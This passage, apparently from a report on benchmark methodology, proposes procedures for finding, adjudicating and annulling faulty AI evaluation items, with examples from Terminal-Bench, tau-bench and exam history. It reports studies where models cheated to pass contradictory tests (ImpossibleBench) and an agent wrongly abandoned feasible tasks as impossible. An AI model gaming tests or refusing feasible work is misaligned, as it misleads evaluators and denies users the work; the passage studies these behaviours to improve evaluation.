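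| 2. Have someone other than the author check the item | Clairvoyance test, moderators' review | Some benchmarks |
| 3. Run trial solutions | None, since nobody can try out the future | Common for coding and agent tasks |
| 4. Fix the grounds for annulment | Metaculus's published grounds | New as a step before testing |
| 5. Log anomalies | Forecasters' comments | Some benchmarks |
| 6. Let models report faulty items | Forecasters' comments | Experiments; a report separate from the answer is new |
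| 7. Adjudicate without knowing which model is affected | Judges with no bets | Partial; hiding the scores as well is new |
| 8. Apply one ruling to every model and publish it | One public resolution for all forecasters | Some benchmarks |
| 9. Rescore under a new version number | Re-resolution | Some benchmarks |
| 10. Report scores with and without annulled items | None | A few audits |

### Before testing

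Whoever writes an item should first write down what a response must do to pass, separately from the instructions and the tests. Someone can then check that every test matches one of these criteria, and that the instructions state each criterion or make it easy to infer. *Benchmarks as Software* reports an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair. The instructions and tests disagreed in 57% of those 28. On five tasks, repairs made mainly to the tests raised the pass rate from 15% or less to over 50%.

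The second step adapts the clairvoyance test. A reader who could see every possible response should be able to sort them into passes and failures without asking the author. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators should get a second or third opinion before approving a question that breaks a guideline. For *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding benchmark, an AI judge checks whether an agent could infer each tested behaviour from the task materials or common local knowledge.

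The reader should also solve the item before seeing the reference answer, to avoid the oversights of FrontierMath's second reviewers. The review software for *DataSpace* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark, shows the reference result only after the reviewer submits an answer.

Trial solutions test the environment and the grader. Where resource limits were too tight, Terminal-Bench's maintainers now allow at least 1.5 times what the known correct solution needs. Rerunning that solution is particularly good at finding tasks that broke because a website or software package changed. The cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks had broken this way.

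Evaluators should also submit an empty response. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which simulates customer service. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and outscored an agent based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer wanted something the rules forbade, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checked only that the booking records were unchanged.

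Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, graders and reporting. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found faults in the tasks of seven, the graders of seven and the reporting of all ten. They also used it to revise CVE-Bench, a set of web hacking tasks. Its grader had counted one kind of attack as successful whenever a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran. The revision removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. Some developers now report against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does so and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap.

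The checklist has no entry on annulling tasks after a test, so evaluators need to add one. They should fix the grounds before anyone sees a score. The following grounds adapt those of Metaculus:

- The wording supports more than one answer, and the grader accepts only some of them.
- The tests enforce a requirement that a competent reader could not infer.
- Experts cannot establish the answer.
- A fault in the environment stops a correct solution from passing.

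A low pass rate or a surprising result is not on the list. Neither is a wrong reference answer, which the evaluator can correct.

### During testing

The evaluator should log every crash, missing file, network failure and time-out. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, over half of all failed attempts ended in a time-out. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools. A much longer time limit removed most of a 20-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4. Adjudicators need to know whether a model gave a wrong answer or was still working, although a time-out doesn't prove that a task is faulty.

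Models can report faults as well, and giving them a way to do so can reduce false passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. When models could instead stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

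It can also change how well models do on sound items. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a valid version and an impossible one. In the first test, models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve". In the second, the labels were "solved" and "flawed", and a model that chose "flawed" had to name and explain the defect.

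| Model | Impossible problems rejected, before and after | Valid problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 and 30 of 30 | 28 and 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 and 30 of 30 | 24 and 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 and 30 of 30 | 29 and 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 and 15 of 16 | 11 and 7 of 16 |

Every model in a comparison should therefore get the same reporting option. The report should probably be separate from the answer, so that a model can describe a suspected fault and still give its best response. Reporting would bring no credit or penalty and would only send the item to the adjudicators. Nobody seems to have tested whether this avoids the drop on valid problems.

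Many reports will be false alarms. With the "flawed" label, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 impossible problems but also 2 of the 30 valid ones. At those rates, a test of 400 items with 20 flawed ones would produce 20 correct reports and about 25 false ones. Agents can also be wrong about what is possible. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a system for learning robot skills in which the coordinating agent abandoned several tasks as impossible, although robots in other runs succeeded at each of them at least 90% of the time. In several cases, the agent drew the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement.

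### After testing

Adjudicators should not know which model produced a response, which company made it, or how a ruling would change its score. UMA voters know their own bets, but an evaluator can easily remove a model's name from a file. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions with several right answers, came close to this. At least two annotators independently judged each question after seeing the reference answer and four anonymous AI answers. If they disagreed, a third settled the answer or discarded the question. It would have been better to also hide which answer was the reference.

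The panel also needs a voting rule and some independence from the item's author. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, required at least three experts and a two-thirds majority for a ruling, but the experts came from the consortium that wrote the questions and may have known who wrote which. Moore and Diana describe a study of 36 exam questions and their revised versions. Ten outside raters found no significant improvement overall, while the study's four researchers preferred the revisions. The researchers had also agreed on a common rating standard, which may explain some of the difference, but people who revise an item should still let others judge the revision.

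The panel should review a random sample of passes as well as the failures and reported faults, since a review of failures alone tends to raise scores. Its rulings must apply to every model. For example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used ImpossibleBench, excluded the same coding tasks for all models. It left out a task if the altered test file didn't compile, failed with a particular error or lacked a file from the original. Anyone with the files can check these exclusions, which removed 54 of 348 tasks from one set and 66 of 348 from another.

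A public log should record each ruling, its grounds, the evidence, the vote and the effect on scores. Terminal-Bench publishes its revisions and the discussion behind them. Terminal-Bench-LILT records every action in its review system, but only people inside the organisation can see the record. A public log would make it harder to treat similar items differently, as UMA voters did with the New York primary and the Detroit Grand Prix.

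Evaluators can rescore saved responses after a change to the reference answer or grader, but they need new responses after a change to the wording. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, add a third case, in which no answer has enough support. The item then stays unresolved, and anyone who excludes it must report the number of items before and after the exclusion.

Correcting a grader can take little work and change scores substantially. In one set of 96 tax questions, the grader deleted decimal points before reading the answer, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both faults and regraded the same answers, three models went from 8 or 9 accepted answers to between 87 and 91.

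Another of their examples shows why evaluators should publish scores with and without the excluded items. The grader for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, silently skipped any question for which it had no readable answer. Gemma 4 31B scored 58.0% on the remaining 232 questions, almost level with Haiku 5.5, which had answered all 285. Counting Gemma's 53 missing answers as failures reduced its score to 47.2%.

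### One faulty task from start to finish

A Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called query-optimize asks an agent to make a database query more efficient. Its tests also required the database file to stay identical, byte for byte, but this requirement wasn't in the instructions. The example below uses this real fault with invented models, votes and scores.

The first two steps should have exposed it. Listing the pass criteria would have revealed a test with no matching instruction. A reader who saw only the instructions might have asked whether the agent could add an index, which speeds up searches without changing the data but does alter the file. Running the reference solution would not have helped, because it leaves the file alone and therefore passes. To find overly strict tests, the evaluator has to try a second correct solution that works differently.

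Suppose the task goes into use anyway. Model A adds an index and returns the right rows quickly, but it fails the task. It reports that it is unclear from the instructions whether the database may be changed. Model B rewrites only the query and passes. In the log, the file comparison is the only check that A failed.

Three adjudicators receive the instructions, the tests and both attempts, with the models' names removed. They decide whether a competent programmer could have inferred the restriction. One thinks so, because a request to improve a query isn't permission to change the database. The other two disagree, so the evaluator annuls the task for both models, and B loses a pass. Each model had passed 60 of the 89 tasks, or 67.4%. A now has 60 of 88 (68.2%) and B has 59 of 88 (67.0%).

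The maintainers can then repair the task in two ways. If they delete the file comparison, they can regrade the saved attempts, and A passes. But agents would then be free to alter the database, which the author may have wanted to prevent. If they add the restriction to the instructions, the original purpose survives, but both models have to try again because neither knew the rule. Terminal-Bench's maintainers chose the second repair. If both models pass the new version, A finishes with 61 of 89 (68.5%) and B with 60 (67.4%). The log entry could read:

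> We annulled version 2.0 of the query-optimize task for all models by two votes to one. The tests require an unchanged database file, but the instructions do not mention this. One attempt returned the correct rows and failed only the test for an unchanged file. Without the task, model A's score rises from 67.4% to 68.2% and model B's falls from 67.4% to 67.0%. Version 2.1 states the requirement, and we have retested both models.

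### How exams treat faulty questions

Exam boards have long had to choose between dropping a faulty question and giving everyone the mark. In 1982 the SAT, a US college admissions test, asked how many times a small circle would turn as it rolled around one three times as wide. The correct answer, four, was not among the five options. After three students pointed this out, the testing company dropped the question and rescored about 300,000 tests.

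If every question carries one mark, dropping a faulty question and crediting everyone for it leave the candidates in the same order, but the two methods can give different results at a fixed pass mark. Suppose one of 40 questions is faulty and a candidate gets 29 of the other 39 right. Dropping the question gives 74.4%, and crediting everyone gives 30 out of 40, or 75%. If the pass mark is 75%, the candidate passes only when everyone is credited.

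For an AI leaderboard, dropping the item makes more sense than crediting every model, which would give each one points for something it may not be able to do. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, crediting the model is the cautious choice, and the evaluator should report that score beside the others. If an item has two defensible answers, the evaluator can keep it and accept both, as exam boards sometimes do.

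Neither method compensates a student who wasted ten minutes on an impossible question and had to rush the rest. This matters less in AI testing if each item has its own time and compute limits.

### What the procedure costs

FutureSearch's expert spent 13 minutes per forecasting question. If three reviewers each spent that long on every item of a 400-item test, the review would take 400 × 3 × 13 minutes, or 260 hours, though harder items take much longer.

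Reviewers for *AgentHop* (2026), a set of questions about scientific papers, took a median of 88 seconds per item, but an AI model had already broken each answer into claims for them to check. Professionals who judged the grading of coding agents' work for *SWE-Cycle* (2026) averaged one task an hour.

| Type of review | Time per item | 400 items, three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims that an AI model has laid out | 88 seconds | 29 hours |
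| Looking up the outcome of a forecasting question | 13 minutes | 260 hours |
| Judging a coding agent's work | 1 hour | 1,200 hours |
| Solving an eight-hour task from scratch | 8 hours | 9,600 hours |

Hard tasks cost more to review because a reviewer can't judge the reference answer without redoing much of the work. They also tend to have several valid solutions, all of which the grader has to accept, and few people are qualified to review them. Cutting review time is risky, as the quick reviews of Humanity's Last Exam showed.

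Using only one reviewer would save two-thirds of the time, but experts often disagree. For *SUREON* (2026), a benchmark based on surgical videos, two reviewers each decided whether to approve the same 74 questions, and they agreed on only 52 (70%). As a compromise, one person could check every item and two more could check the doubtful ones. If a quarter of the 400 items were doubtful, this would take 600 reviews instead of 1,200. At 13 minutes per review, that is 130 hours. Rechecking a random sample of the other 300 items would give an idea of how many faults the first reviewer had missed.

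AI reviewers can help identify doubtful items, but they miss some faults. The software that found faults in Terminal-Bench also examined 34 tasks from a collection of other benchmarks and flagged 14. People reviewed all 34 and confirmed 12 of the 14. They also found that the software had missed a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

### Objections

Developers could use annulment to remove results they don't like. When models' scores are close, a few questions can change the ranking substantially. According to Truong and colleagues, about 5% of GSM8K's questions were invalid, and revising the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. A developer who could choose which questions to challenge might produce a similar change even if the questions had no errors.

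Fixed grounds for annulment, anonymous responses and a single ruling for all models make it harder to use annulments to favour one model. Publishing scores with and without the annulled items shows readers how much the annulments mattered. A developer could still send only its own model's failures for review, and adjudicators might recognise a model by its style. When a score affects whether a company can release a model, someone outside the company should therefore choose the items for review and appoint the panel.

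Real work is full of unclear requests, so a benchmark with no ambiguity would leave out a skill that matters. Evaluators should remove only accidental ambiguity, where the author didn't notice a second reading. Intended ambiguity can stay if the pass criteria accept every reasonable way of handling it, such as asking a question or stating an assumption. A hidden test that accepts only one reading mostly measures whether the model guessed which reading the author intended.

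*BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents notice the risks in ordinary workplace requests, shows how to do this. A user might say that an approval arrived this morning, though the records still list it as pending. The reviewers accept that the user may have newer information, unless the workplace's rules require more, such as written sign-off. They leave the conflict in the task and use the rules to determine what the agent should do.

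Removing intended ambiguity can produce a different test. Xiao and Cai examined a set of airline tasks that didn't say how to allocate baggage when the rules allowed several ways. Adding an instruction to minimise the cost would settle the answer, but they consider the result an amended task rather than a corrected one. Evaluators who want both clear and deliberately ambiguous items should score them separately.

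Publishing the rulings could also leak items into training data. This does little harm if the evaluator has permanently removed the item, unless its content is hazardous. If the item remains in use, the log can give its number, the ground for the ruling, the vote and the change in scores, while the evidence goes to an independent body such as a government AI institute. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full ruling, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Once the evaluator retires the item, it can release the ruling, and anyone can check the text against the fingerprint. Until then, outsiders have to trust the independent body's assessment that the ruling was fair.
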